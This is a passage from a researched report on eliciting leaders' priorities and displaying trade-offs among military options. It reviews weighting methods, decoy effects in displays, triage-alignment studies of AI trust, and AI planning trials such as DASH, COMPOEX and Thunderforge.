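When the weights come from a ranking, the formula creates the bias even if the leader is perfectly consistent. Suppose the staff again splits allies into those who send forces and those who lend bases, and the leader ranks these third and fourth. The formula for four criteria gives them weights of 0.15 and 0.06, so allies count for a total of 0.21 instead of 0.11. If every plan scores the same on both criteria as it did on allies, air strikes go from beating the blockade by 59 to 54 to losing by 55 to 57.

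### Do the questions reveal priorities or create them?

These results fit an idea that the psychologist Paul Slovic did much to develop, that people often construct a preference when asked, partly from what the question provides, rather than reporting one they already had. An analyst who elicits a leader's weights would then be helping to shape them.

Some of the best recent evidence that people's stated priorities depend on how they are asked comes from *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026). In the study, 336 people answered trade-off questions about choosing an apartment on three criteria. One version of the questions compared the most important criterion with each of the others, and another compared the least important criterion with each of the others. The same people gave the criteria different weights in the two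 versions, although the apartments were the same. Using both the most and least important criteria as reference points reduced the effect.

On the other hand, all five methods picked the same job for 69% of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants, which would be unlikely if people made up their priorities entirely on the spot. Even the neglect of ranges may be a sign of stable values. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, and in five of them people's weights did not respond to the range at all. Beattie and Baron concluded that people hold "true weights" that stay the same across situations, and speculated that these have a moral basis. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, similarly suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes.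 On this view, a leader who refuses to adjust her weight on deaths may know exactly what she thinks about deaths and be mistaken only in expressing it in units the formula can't use.

The range made a large difference in only one of Beattie and Baron's experiments, which used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. People seem to rely more on the question when they have less experience to draw on. Most heads of government have probably thought about how many soldiers' deaths they could justify, but few can have thought about what a percentage point of war risk is worth. Much of what a leader tells an analyst about war risk may therefore be a product of the questions, whereas much of what she says about deaths may reflect what she already believes. This is a guess based on experiments about jobs, apartments and the like,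 mostly with students, and nobody has run them with heads of government.

Even if elicitation partly creates a leader's priorities, a priority that she has just formed and then examined is better than a staff default that nobody has examined. The staff also had to arrive at its weights somehow, and she can't correct the rate at which they trade one goal for another if she has never seen it.

This reply is convincing only if she actually examines it. She needs to see which plan her answers favour, answer again by a second method, and be free to change her mind. Pöyhönen recommends combining methods this way and reports early results from small groups in which learning how the weighting works reduced the biases. If swing weighting favours the blockade and AHP favours air strikes, the analyst has to tell her. An analyst who picks one method and reports only its result replaces the staff's hidden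 judgment with another hidden judgment. A staff with a favourite plan could also choose whichever method supports it, so the leader's own office should choose the method before anyone knows the results.

### Why a leader may refuse to answer

Some leaders will not answer such questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for weighing something people hold sacred, such as a human life, against something ordinary, such as money. Voters may condemn a politician for making the comparison, whatever the result. If a prime minister's papers recorded that one ally is worth 40 lives, her opponents would quote that line against her, and the families of the dead might too. She may also refuse because she sincerely believes that no such number exists.

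Leaders can compare deaths and war risk in public more easily because both involve lives. Weighing lives against the loss of allies is more awkward. An adviser could argue that allies save lives in later crises, but without evidence from the staff, that argument only disguises the trade-off. Leaders who refuse to say how they weigh allies against lives still make the trade-off when they choose a plan.

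A leader can avoid saying what she would trade lives for by setting a hard limit. "No more than 500 deaths" sounds like a protection for human life. But if the limit leaks, newspapers may report that she was prepared to accept 500 deaths.

Ranges are more flexible than single numbers, and they suit a cabinet particularly well because one range can cover all the ministers' views, so no minister has to commit to an exact figure. Pöyhönen describes a trial in which groups used ranges to judge traffic plans for the Helsinki area. They could narrow the ranges until one plan came out ahead, and the method helped to structure their discussion.

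A leader might also answer more frankly in a private session with one trusted analyst, with no figures in the minutes. But part of the case for showing trade-offs is that elected leaders should answer for these judgments, which is difficult if nobody else knows what they were. One compromise is to keep the leader's exchange rates between outcomes private but record what she gave up and what she got. The minutes could list the blockade's estimated deaths, risk of war and effect on allies beside those of air strikes, and state that the leader judged the difference worthwhile. Parliament could then question her about the decision without seeing her exchange rates.

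### Measuring the priorities of military medics

The US military has tried to measure people's priorities without asking them to assign weights. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right (DARPA 2022). Its main test case is battlefield triage, where a medic must choose whom to treat first. Researchers give medics hard cases, infer their priorities from their choices, and check how closely an AI system's choices match.

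*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides a set of medical triage cases for testing language models. The cases cover six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software that adjusts these attributes by changing the instructions given to a model. In one case, a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The unadjusted model chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers set moral desert to high, it chose the other person because that person had more "moral merit".

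Measuring people's priorities turned out to be harder than adjusting an AI to match them. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. How closely an AI matched their priorities did not predict whether they trusted it. In the next trial, which gave clearer information about how badly hurt each patient was, people were more willing to trust an AI that put the same priority as they did on saving the most lives. A match on patients' future quality of life made no clear difference until the team rescored the answers by a new method, so that result needs a fresh trial to confirm it. Cohn and colleagues also estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, which is far more than they asked and probably more than a president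 would answer.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, on four attributes, including whether they favoured patients from their own unit. When participants had to choose between an AI matched to their priorities and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. But the correlation between the closeness of the match and their trust ratings was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. These findings are compatible because even a slight preference can settle a forced choice.

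*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 263 civilians without medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations mostly helped when people already agreed with the AI. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran its own trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025, and told participants only afterwards that the "medic" they had judged was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* announced the trials in March 2026, before the analysis was complete.

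All these studies measure trust, which is different from good judgment. A medic who favours his own unit may well trust an AI that does the same, although the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. Similarly, an AI tool tuned to a president's profile would again produce a single recommendation, and the president would be more inclined to accept it without asking what the trade-offs were.

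Profiles would be more useful for comparing a leader with a tool before a crisis. An analyst could give both the same pairs of outcomes. If the tool's choices trade 15 deaths against each percentage point of war risk and the leader's trade 30, the leader knows where to distrust the tool's advice. The triage attributes are not designed to measure such trade-offs. A high score for saving the most lives shows that a medic leans that way, but not how much of something else the medic would give up to save one more life. McVay and colleagues list helping decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action as possible future research.

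## Controlled experiments on displays of options

An experiment can give the same decision to hundreds of people and change only what they see, which nobody can do in a real crisis. Most participants in the experiments on displays were students, engineers or members of the public. Their tasks were to send out fire trucks, compare designs, pick lottery tickets or invest imaginary money. The results are therefore better evidence of how people read and use a display than of how a president would choose between two ways of fighting a war.

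### Option awareness

Researchers at Indiana University and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, spent several years designing displays for emergency dispatchers. Responders had told them, "Just give us more situation awareness and we will make better decisions." Situation awareness means knowing what is going on. The researchers thought this was not enough, because a dispatcher can know a fire's exact location and size without knowing whether to send two trucks or four. They used the term *option awareness* for understanding how the options compare.

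*Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, by Drury, Klein and colleagues, explains how the display works. The software runs many simulations of one option, such as sending three trucks to an explosion. Each run varies things the dispatcher can't control, such as the size of the explosion, the share of trucks that get through and the delay from traffic. The software then gives each run a single cost, which includes the cost of sending the trucks, the property damage, the casualties and the risk of being short of trucks for the next emergency. A *box plot* summarises the runs. A line across the box marks the median cost, and lines above and below the box extend to the worst and best cases.

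The dispatcher sees one box plot for each number of trucks, side by side. In an example from Drury and colleagues, sending one truck has the lowest cost in the median, best and worst cases, so there is little to debate. In other cases, the best choice depends on how much risk the dispatcher will accept. *Sympathetic Decisions* (Drury, Klein and colleagues, 2013) shows three options that would look identical in a table of averages because their average costs are the same, although one has both the best possible outcome and the worst.

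The team tested the display with 40 simulated emergencies, including fires, riots and burglaries. Participants decided how many vehicles to send to each. One group saw only a description of the emergency, while the other also saw how each number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes. According to Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'*, the group with the display chose the correct number 67% of the time, against 42% for the other group. The group with the display was also much more confident, and generally took no longer despite having more to read. Drury and colleagues say their earlier work showed faster decisions too, so the effect on speed may depend on the task.

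The team has also proposed software that finds the conditions under which an option fails, as analysts do in robust decision making. In one set of simulated fires, sending two trucks or fewer always ended badly. Sending more than three from Station B always ended well if the fire was small and the trucks arrived in under seven minutes, so a dispatcher would want to check the traffic before choosing a station. Drury and colleagues illustrated the idea with mock-ups and a prototype but had not yet validated it with users.

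### What counted as a correct answer

The correct number of vehicles depended on the experimenters' scoring rule. The cost score that Drury and colleagues describe is the property damage plus the value of any lives lost, taken from insurance tables. Suppose a third truck costs $20,000, including the risk of leaving another district uncovered, and reduces the chance of one death by one percentage point. Sending it is worthwhile only if a life is worth more than $2 million. A dispatcher who values a life at $5 million would send the truck, but this would count as a mistake under a scoring rule that values a life at $1 million.

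The participants without the display tended to send too few vehicles. They may have underestimated the emergencies or placed more value on keeping vehicles in reserve than the scoring rule assigned. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right. The 67% is good evidence that people can read a display of options, but it isn't evidence that the display helped anyone act on their own values.

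The comparison group also had no recommendation, whereas the usual alternative to a trade-off display is a staff that recommends one plan. In the dispatch task, software that knew the scoring rule could have printed the best number of vehicles, and anyone who followed it would presumably have beaten the 67%. A recommendation is hard to improve on when there is one agreed way to score outcomes, and the argument for showing trade-offs applies only when there isn't.

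In a better test, researchers would first find out what the participants value. They could ask officers to choose between pairs of outcomes and use the answers to work out each officer's exchange rates. Weeks later, half the officers would receive a recommendation for air strikes based on the staff's rate of 15 deaths per percentage point of war risk, and the other half would see the trade-offs. An officer who had valued a point of war risk at 30 deaths and an ally at 40 should choose the blockade. If more such officers chose it with the display than with the recommendation, the display would have helped them act on their own values, as its advocates say it does.

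A later tool, which Drury and colleagues describe in *Sympathetic Decisions*, came closer to showing a real trade-off. It is a display for borrowing fire trucks from neighbouring towns, and it shows how soon the trucks would arrive and, separately, how badly the loan would affect the towns that lent them. But in the main example, four ways of borrowing 11 trucks have the same arrival times and very different effects on the lenders. The option that affects the lenders least is therefore the best, and responders can choose it without weighing faster arrival against a neighbour's safety. Emergency responders used the display in their real-life roles during a week-long exercise. The study reported qualitative results, which can show whether responders found the display usable but not whether it improved their choices.

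### Showing that two options are too close to call

A display can also help by showing people that they don't know which option is better. Dong (2012) built two versions of a weighted comparison matrix at the University of Minnesota, described in *Visualizing Uncertainty Information in Engineering Design Processes*. In the first, an engineer gives each design a single score on each criterion. In the second, the engineer draws a range for each score, and the software shows each total as a bar. If the bars for the top two designs overlap, either could be the better one.

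In the first experiment, 22 engineers used both versions, as well as their usual paper or spreadsheet, to compare options from their current projects. With single scores, they were equally likely to feel they had enough information whether or not the top designs overlapped. With ranges, they felt less well informed when the designs overlapped, as they should have. Their confidence fell too, although the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.09).

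The ranges may also have helped the engineers work out what to investigate next. The correlation between how much they wanted to research a criterion and how much it contributed to the overall uncertainty was 0.48 with ranges and 0.24 with single scores, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. A week later, 8 of the 10 more experienced engineers had followed up on their plans, compared with 5 of the 12 less experienced ones.

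In the second experiment, nine teams with 33 students in all each saw one version. The teams with ranges were again more aware that they lacked information, and they talked more. They also reported a higher workload, averaging 4.3 out of 10 against 3.5 for the other teams, mainly because of extra mental effort and time pressure. Dong's analysis treats the 33 students as independent even though teammates had just discussed the same decision, so the evidence is weaker than the significance tests suggest.

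Neither experiment measured whether the engineers chose better designs. Overlapping bars can also make people too doubtful that one option is better than another. If two robot grippers need the same motor and nobody knows its price, both will have wide cost ranges, even if one is certain to be cheaper. As with the experts' estimates of war risk, the display should also show the range of the difference between the leading options.

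Dong's display lowered confidence, while the dispatch display raised it. These results are compatible, because the dispatchers' display usually pointed to a best answer and Dong's showed when there wasn't one. Higher confidence isn't always a benefit, though, since the dispatchers with the display were still wrong a third of the time and may have been more confident about those mistakes too.

Reading a display correctly and making a good decision with it are also different skills. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) tested them separately in two experiments with 601 people, using several kinds of chart and both a sports and a humanitarian scenario. Earlier research had found that people's decisions were less accurate than their readings of the same information. The first experiment was inconclusive, and in the second, decisions were more accurate than readings. Given these mixed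 results, it would be unwise to assume that a leader who can explain a chart correctly will also use it well, or that one who struggles to explain it will choose badly.

### How a bad option can help a similar one

The other options on the list can change which one people prefer. Suppose two options have different strengths, and somebody adds a third that is worse than the first in every respect but better than the second in some. People often become more likely to choose the first, which now looks good by comparison, even though an option that nobody should want shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. Huber, Payne and Puto described this *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, in 1982.

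The ground assault on the island list may act as a decoy, because the raid dominates it but air strikes do not. A leader who can't decide how many deaths a percentage point of war risk is worth may be relieved to make the easier comparison between the raid and the assault. She may then feel she has a reason to choose the raid, although she has learned nothing about whether it is better than air strikes. The blockade also dominates the assault and might benefit too, but the raid resembles the assault more closely.

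Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the effect depends on how the options are displayed. They randomly assigned participants to see a list with or without a decoy, and to see one of the attributes as a number or as a picture. The picture was a wheel with the chance of winning shaded in for the gambles, and a photo showing the image quality for the televisions. The table gives the share who chose the option the decoy was meant to help.

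| Option | Format | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Number | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photo | 53% | 35% |

The decoy raised the target's share by 14 to 24 percentage points with numbers but had no reliable effect with pictures. Even the large fall for the television did not recur when the researchers repeated that study with about 4,000 people. They also found no decoy effect in any of 19 studies with more natural choices, such as tasting drinks. Frederick and colleagues conclude that the effect has little practical importance, because shoppers rarely see every quality of a product as a number.

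This is a good argument about shoppers, but it gives little reassurance to a head of government, who can't try a blockade before choosing it. A briefing table that lists 400 deaths, 11% and five allies is very close to the format in which the effect appears.

The rows without decoys show that format alone can affect a choice. When people saw the chances of the $516 gamble as numbers, 14% chose it, compared with 24% when they saw them on a wheel. For the television, the share rose from 33% to 53%. These differences are nearly as large as the decoy effects. A staff could therefore influence a leader by its choice of chart, even with accurate figures and no decoys.

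Graphs don't always prevent the decoy effect. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2017) found it in scatter plots with many options. A scatter plot lets people read each option's values off labelled axes, so it may work more like a table of numbers than like a photo or a wheel.

### What a trade-off frontier removes

A display that shows only the trade-off frontier leaves out every dominated option, including the ground assault, and so removes the ordinary kind of decoy. Highlighting the frontier but still showing the dominated options seems to be less effective. Dimara, Bailly and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, asked 207 people to make 20 choices each between lottery tickets on a scatter plot, where some tickets offered a higher chance of winning and others a bigger prize. For one group, the researchers outlined the tickets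 on the frontier in orange.

On the ordinary plot, people were 11 percentage points more likely to choose the ticket with the better chance when the decoys were near it than when they were near the ticket with the bigger prize. With the orange outlines, the difference was about six points smaller, at five points, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a reduction of 12 points to an increase of one. Participants with the outlines also finished faster, in just over two minutes on average instead of nearly nine. They chose dominated tickets more often, in 5.3% of cases against 2.4%, so some may have clicked without much thought.

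In a second experiment, with 203 people, having participants delete dominated options from the plot before choosing greatly reduced the effect. But Dimara and colleagues warn against letting software hide these options, because it may not account for all of the decision-maker's criteria. A sensible compromise is to leave dominated options off the main display and list them on another page, each with the option that beats it.

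Removing dominated options doesn't remove every decoy. In the television study, the decoy cost $339 and had a picture rating of 3.5, while the target cost $350 and had a rating of 5.5. Because the decoy was $11 cheaper, the target did not dominate it, and a frontier display would have kept both. Yet this decoy produced the largest increase in the table. A staff that wanted air strikes could do the same by adding a version that would cause 190 deaths instead of 200 but raise the war risk from 16% to 19% and lose two more allies. Hardly any leader would want this version, but it would be on the frontier because it has the fewest deaths.

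An adviser can look for such options by checking what each one gains over the one most similar to it. The second version of the air strikes saves ten lives but raises the risk of war by three percentage points and loses two allies. At the staff's rates, those drawbacks are equivalent to about 92 deaths, so even the staff that proposed it wouldn't recommend it. Grouping similar plans and showing one from each group would usually remove it.

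### Why the middle option may gain

People also tend to favour options with middling values, a tendency called the *compromise effect*. Dimara and colleagues note that highlighting the frontier doesn't reduce this effect, because people choose the compromise from among the options on the frontier. In the island example, the raid lies between air strikes and the blockade on deaths, war risk and allies. Taking the ground assault off the list removes one bad reason to choose the raid, but also makes it easier to see that the raid is in the middle. A frontier display could therefore weaken the decoy effect but strengthen the compromise effect. None of these experiments tested whether it does both.

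A staff can also change which option is in the middle. Suppose it adds a longer, looser blockade that would cause 900 deaths, carry a 2% chance of a wider war and keep eight allies. No other plan dominates this one, so it belongs on the frontier. The original blockade then no longer has the lowest risk of a wider war, and it may seem more moderate although nothing about it has changed.

Adding a middle option can affect how cautious people are. *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds* asked people to decide whether to close or open a school, and gave some of them a third option of delaying the opening. Numerical probabilities improved decisions in both cases. But people with two options made more mistakes by taking too much risk than by taking too little, while the reverse was true of people with three. A leader's apparent attitude to risk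 may therefore depend partly on whether the staff has offered a middle option.

A leader who is unsure of her priorities might sensibly pick the middle option, the raid, because it limits how badly she can go wrong, which is the aim of the minimax-regret rule. Her advisers can check whether the list influenced her choice by offering the plans in pairs. If she prefers air strikes to the raid and the blockade to the raid, but picks the raid when she sees all three, the list did influence her, and she should know that before she gives the order.

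### AI that recommends and AI that comments

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI assistant that gives recommendations with one that helps people develop their own reasoning. The 21 participants managed an imaginary investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old, using both assistants in random order. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked participants to write down their plan and their reasons, then inserted comments into what they had written.

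| | AI that recommends | AI that comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the returns | 43% | 67% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

With the recommending AI, people spent half as long and looked at fewer alternatives than with the commenting AI, yet more of them felt confident. One participant admitted to following its suggestions "without thinking too much about it". If leaders react the same way, a single recommendation could make them surer of a decision they have examined less. But the study was small, and Reicherts and colleagues report only descriptive statistics. The two assistants also improved how well people spread their investments by similar amounts. The commenting AI did slightly better across countries,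 and the recommending AI slightly better across industries.

The AI that commented tended to stay within the plan people already had. Some people found that it offered little new, and one noticed afterwards that he had been "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". A prime minister who explained to such a tool why she wanted air strikes might get a better argument for air strikes and never hear about the blockade. A trade-off display avoids this because it includes the blockade whatever she thinks at the start.

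Reicherts and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons that are closer to a trade-off display. In one, by Ma and colleagues, an AI recommended an answer, listed the points for and against each answer, or argued against the answer the user preferred. Each approach had advantages, but the task was simple text classification. In the other, Zhang and colleagues studied airline pilots choosing an airport. The AI gathered the relevant information and pointed out constraints at nearby airports instead of recommending one. Pilots accepted this more readily than recommendations and were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't have. They decided faster when they had both the information and a recommendation.

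The pilots' results support giving a leader both the comparison and the general's recommendation. They can't show whether she would rely too much on the general's values. Researchers can tell that a pilot has relied too much on a tool if the pilot accepts its recommendation of a plainly unsuitable airport. But a recommendation for air strikes may contain no factual error, so someone would need a record of the leader's priorities from before she saw it to tell whether she had deferred too much.

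## Trials with military planners and AI planning tools

Few people in the laboratory experiments had ever planned a military operation. Some armed forces have run trials with officers who do this for a living. These trials use much more realistic tasks, but they are small and most lack a proper comparison group.

### Sending weights down the chain of command

A Finnish air commander normally states the intent of an operation in a short text. The air operations centre turns the text into possible plans, a control centre picks one and adds detail, and fighter squadrons choose their tactics and fly it. Each level has to interpret the text, usually without a chance to ask what the commander meant. Virtanen and colleagues tested whether sending numerical weights with the text helps. In their experiment the commander gives the weights to the staff below, whereas a trade-off display is meant to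 inform the leader. The experiment still tests a necessary step, because a leader who resets the weights achieves nothing if the staff can't plan by them.

Two commanders and a group of experts cut ten objectives down to three: losing few aircraft, destroying enemy aircraft and firing few missiles. Each plan specified how far away each flight of four aircraft would launch its missiles, how close it would let the enemy come and how far apart the flights would stay. Five experts wrote rules that ranked all 2,041 resulting options on each objective, and the model turned the ranks into evenly spaced scores. Because the weights apply to ranks, nobody could work out from a weight of 0.60 on survival how many missiles the commander would fire to save one aircraft.

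The commanders gave their weights by five methods. These are two of the four sets of weights they gave for survival:

| Method | Commander A, operation 1 | Commander B, operation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Direct rating | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Swing weighting | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| SMART | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AHP | 0.78 | 0.71 |

For Commander B's second operation, Virtanen and colleagues published the top five options under each weighting method. The same plan, in which all four flights fired from long range, always came first. The next four plans were also the same, though their order varied, and each differed from the first only in that one flight fired from medium range. The choice of method hardly mattered here, perhaps because so many of the 2,041 options were small variations on one another. Air strikes and a blockade differ much more, and in the island example a smaller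 change in the weights was enough to switch between them.

Staff officers then planned two defensive operations for each commander. Some worked from the written intent alone, and others had the text, the weights and the model. Experienced flight leaders and controllers flew the plans in a simulator against an enemy with 50 percent more aircraft. The commanders watched recordings without knowing how each plan had been made, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each run matched their intent. In each cell below, the first figure is for the plan based on text alone and the second is for the plan guided by weights.

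| Commander and operation | Enemy aircraft destroyed | Own aircraft lost | Missiles fired | Commander's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operation 1 | 8 / 24 | 2 / 1 | 13 / 28 | 2 / 4 |
| A, operation 2 | 24 / 12 | 3 / 0 | 36 / 18 | 2 / 4 |
| B, operation 1 | 21 / 12 | 2 / 0 | 38 / 18 | 3 / 5 |
| B, operation 2 | 7 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 18 / 18 | 2 / 5 |
| Total | 60 / 60 | 8 / 1 | 105 / 82 | |

Both kinds of plan destroyed 60 aircraft, but the weight-guided plans cost one aircraft instead of eight and used fewer missiles.

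Commander A's results give the best hint that the weights carried information the text did not. Using direct rating, he gave enemy losses a weight of 0.25 and missiles 0.15 in the first operation, then 0.10 and 0.25 in the second. The weight-guided plans changed accordingly, destroying fewer aircraft and firing fewer missiles in the second operation, while the text-based plans changed in the opposite direction. However, each plan had only one simulated run, and the two operations had different starting positions.

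Commander B said afterwards that he judged the runs by enemy aircraft destroyed and own aircraft lost. Yet enemy losses ranked last among his priorities under all five methods, and in the first operation he gave full marks to the plan that destroyed 12 enemy aircraft rather than the one that destroyed 21. This choice fits his weights, which put survival far ahead of enemy losses, but would be hard to guess from his explanation.

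The experiment can't show that the weights caused the improvement. The officers who had the weights also had a model with 2,041 scored options, and different officers worked from the text alone. A third team with the text and the model, but without the commander's weights, would have helped to separate these effects. Both commanders also cared most about survival, and the weight-guided plan lost fewer aircraft every time, so they may have rated it higher because its results were better. A more telling test would be for staff to also plan with the weights of another commander who had very different priorities, and to see whether each commander could recognise the plan based on his own weights.

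Three of the four weight-guided runs ended with identical figures, which suggests that the staff may have used much the same plan in all three. The enemy followed one fixed set of rules, the model ignored geography, and none of the criteria was political. Virtanen and colleagues call the test exploratory and don't claim that its results apply beyond this case. They also note that experts usually have to build the model in advance, because there may be no time once a crisis starts. A prime minister would therefore have to agree on the criteria before knowing what the conflict will be.

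### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build AI planning tools in a couple of weeks, and military personnel then work on the same problems with and without the tools, or compete against them.

The task in DASH 2 was to match weapons to targets. People produced three options in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI's options would not have worked. A general on the project described the errors as subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the official account, rates the software's accuracy as equal to people's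 and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those 300 were valid, about 90 would contain a mistake. An officer who took one minute to check each option would need five hours for a single problem. Fast generation therefore saves less time than it seems to, unless the software is reliable enough that officers can skip most of the checking or somebody shortens the list first.

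DASH 3 used harder problems, such as planning an air strike and protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes to produce options, 48% of which were workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were workable.

This compares the best of several tools with people in general, and Henley doesn't give a rate for the other tools. The people were also at a disadvantage. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* explains that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. They had to read about 20 pages of documents, and one of them was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten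 the narrative parts so that its software could use them. The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

So the 97% is good evidence that software can keep track of a lot of new information under pressure, but weaker evidence that it would beat an experienced staff on a familiar problem.

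### Civilian deaths, escalation and allies

The criteria the Air Force reported for the DASH 3 tools were risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route. The list doesn't include civilian deaths, escalation or effects on allies. "Risk" could include any of them, but Henley doesn't define it. The published list may also be incomplete, because Ohlund said before the experiment that its tools should help to show gains and losses of opportunity and material, "among others".

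The 97% figure measured whether options were viable and tactically valid. A plan to bomb a radar station on a rival's mainland could pass that test easily and still triple the chance of a wider war. Ignoring that risk may be acceptable for battle managers, who work within limits their superiors set, but it becomes a problem if the same tools supply the options those superiors choose from.

*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a May 2026 Air Force experiment that connected three kinds of AI tool. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities best suited to each action, and the third developed each pairing into a full option, starting with the top-ranked. One captain said his team could now finish a task that had taken up to an hour and have time for four or five more. Ohlund wants such tools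 to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions".

The quality of that menu depends on how the second step defines "best suited", and Henley doesn't give the formula. If the formula counts only the chance of a successful strike, a slower weapon that would alarm the enemy less will rank low, and the options built around it may never reach the commander.

Few results are available from the newer experiments. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says analysis of the May data was still under way, but the early trend was towards faster decisions. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that, after a later DASH event, Ohlund said future experiments would make people "weigh trade-offs" when there is no perfect answer. That task would be closer to a political leader's problem than finding a valid plan is.

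### Two weeks with COMPOEX

An older American system included political effects from the start. DARPA and the US Joint Forces Command built COMPOEX (the Conflict Modeling, Planning, and Outcomes Experimentation Program) to help staffs plan campaigns that combine diplomatic, economic and military action. A planner puts actions on a timeline, and the software simulates their effects on areas such as politics, the economy and infrastructure. An option exploration tool then plots the results over time and shows which variables drove a change.

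Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber (2014), in *A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools*, evaluated the system at a two-week event about stabilising Afghanistan. Of the 25 participants, 15 had military backgrounds and 10 had civilian or government backgrounds. After a week of training, they spent five days planning and explored 592 actions. A separate planning group that used other methods had started from a standard list of 150. The number of actions shows that participants used the tool a great deal, but not that their plan was better. Building the models beforehand had taken about 745 hours of labour over several months.

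Participants seemed to learn about Afghanistan during the event. The evaluators had them judge how closely concepts were related, then compared their answers with those of a former adviser to the US embassy in Kabul. The similarity nearly doubled in nine days. But the participants had also spent those days discussing Afghanistan with one another, and there was no comparison group that did so without the software. The measure also treats one adviser's view as correct.

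The participants had more confidence in the models for exploring the situation than for predicting it. They rated the models' predictive value as neutral, which seems sensible for a simulation of Afghan politics. A display that reduced the same simulations to a single figure for each option would need to convey the same caution about prediction.

COMPOEX made it easy to try different actions, but the teams still ended with a single integrated plan. Participants gave one of their lowest scores when asked whether this plan had more than one branch to allow for competing theories and ambiguous data. They also rated the models low on suitability for strategic planning, the level closest to political leaders. The civilians were more critical than the military participants on both points. A tool can apparently help a staff explore hundreds of actions while the leader still receives only one plan.

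As the week went on, the commander and two deputies also spent less time with the software and more time talking to the planners. Hansberger and colleagues see this as a healthy move from operating the tool to commanding the people who operate it. This shift suggests that a head of government would probably explore trade-offs through an analyst too. The analyst would need to report which questions the leader's change of priorities had answered and which options it had brought back into consideration.

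Three expert observers compared COMPOEX with traditional planning, rating traditional methods before the planning week and COMPOEX after watching it in use. They scored COMPOEX significantly higher on four of the questions, including whether planners could explore combinations of diplomatic, economic and military actions. Hansberger and colleagues call all their results only suggestive because the event lacked full experimental controls.

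### What is known about Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a current Pentagon project for region-wide military planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) lists Thunderforge's intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a region and making strategic assessments. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate war games and "refine proposed courses of action".

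There is much less evidence of how well it works. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the company's e-book, advertises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary that mentions the same e-book, reports more narrowly that planning teams finished *mission analysis* 36% faster, with output at least as good as control groups', in tests by a defence research organisation it doesn't name.

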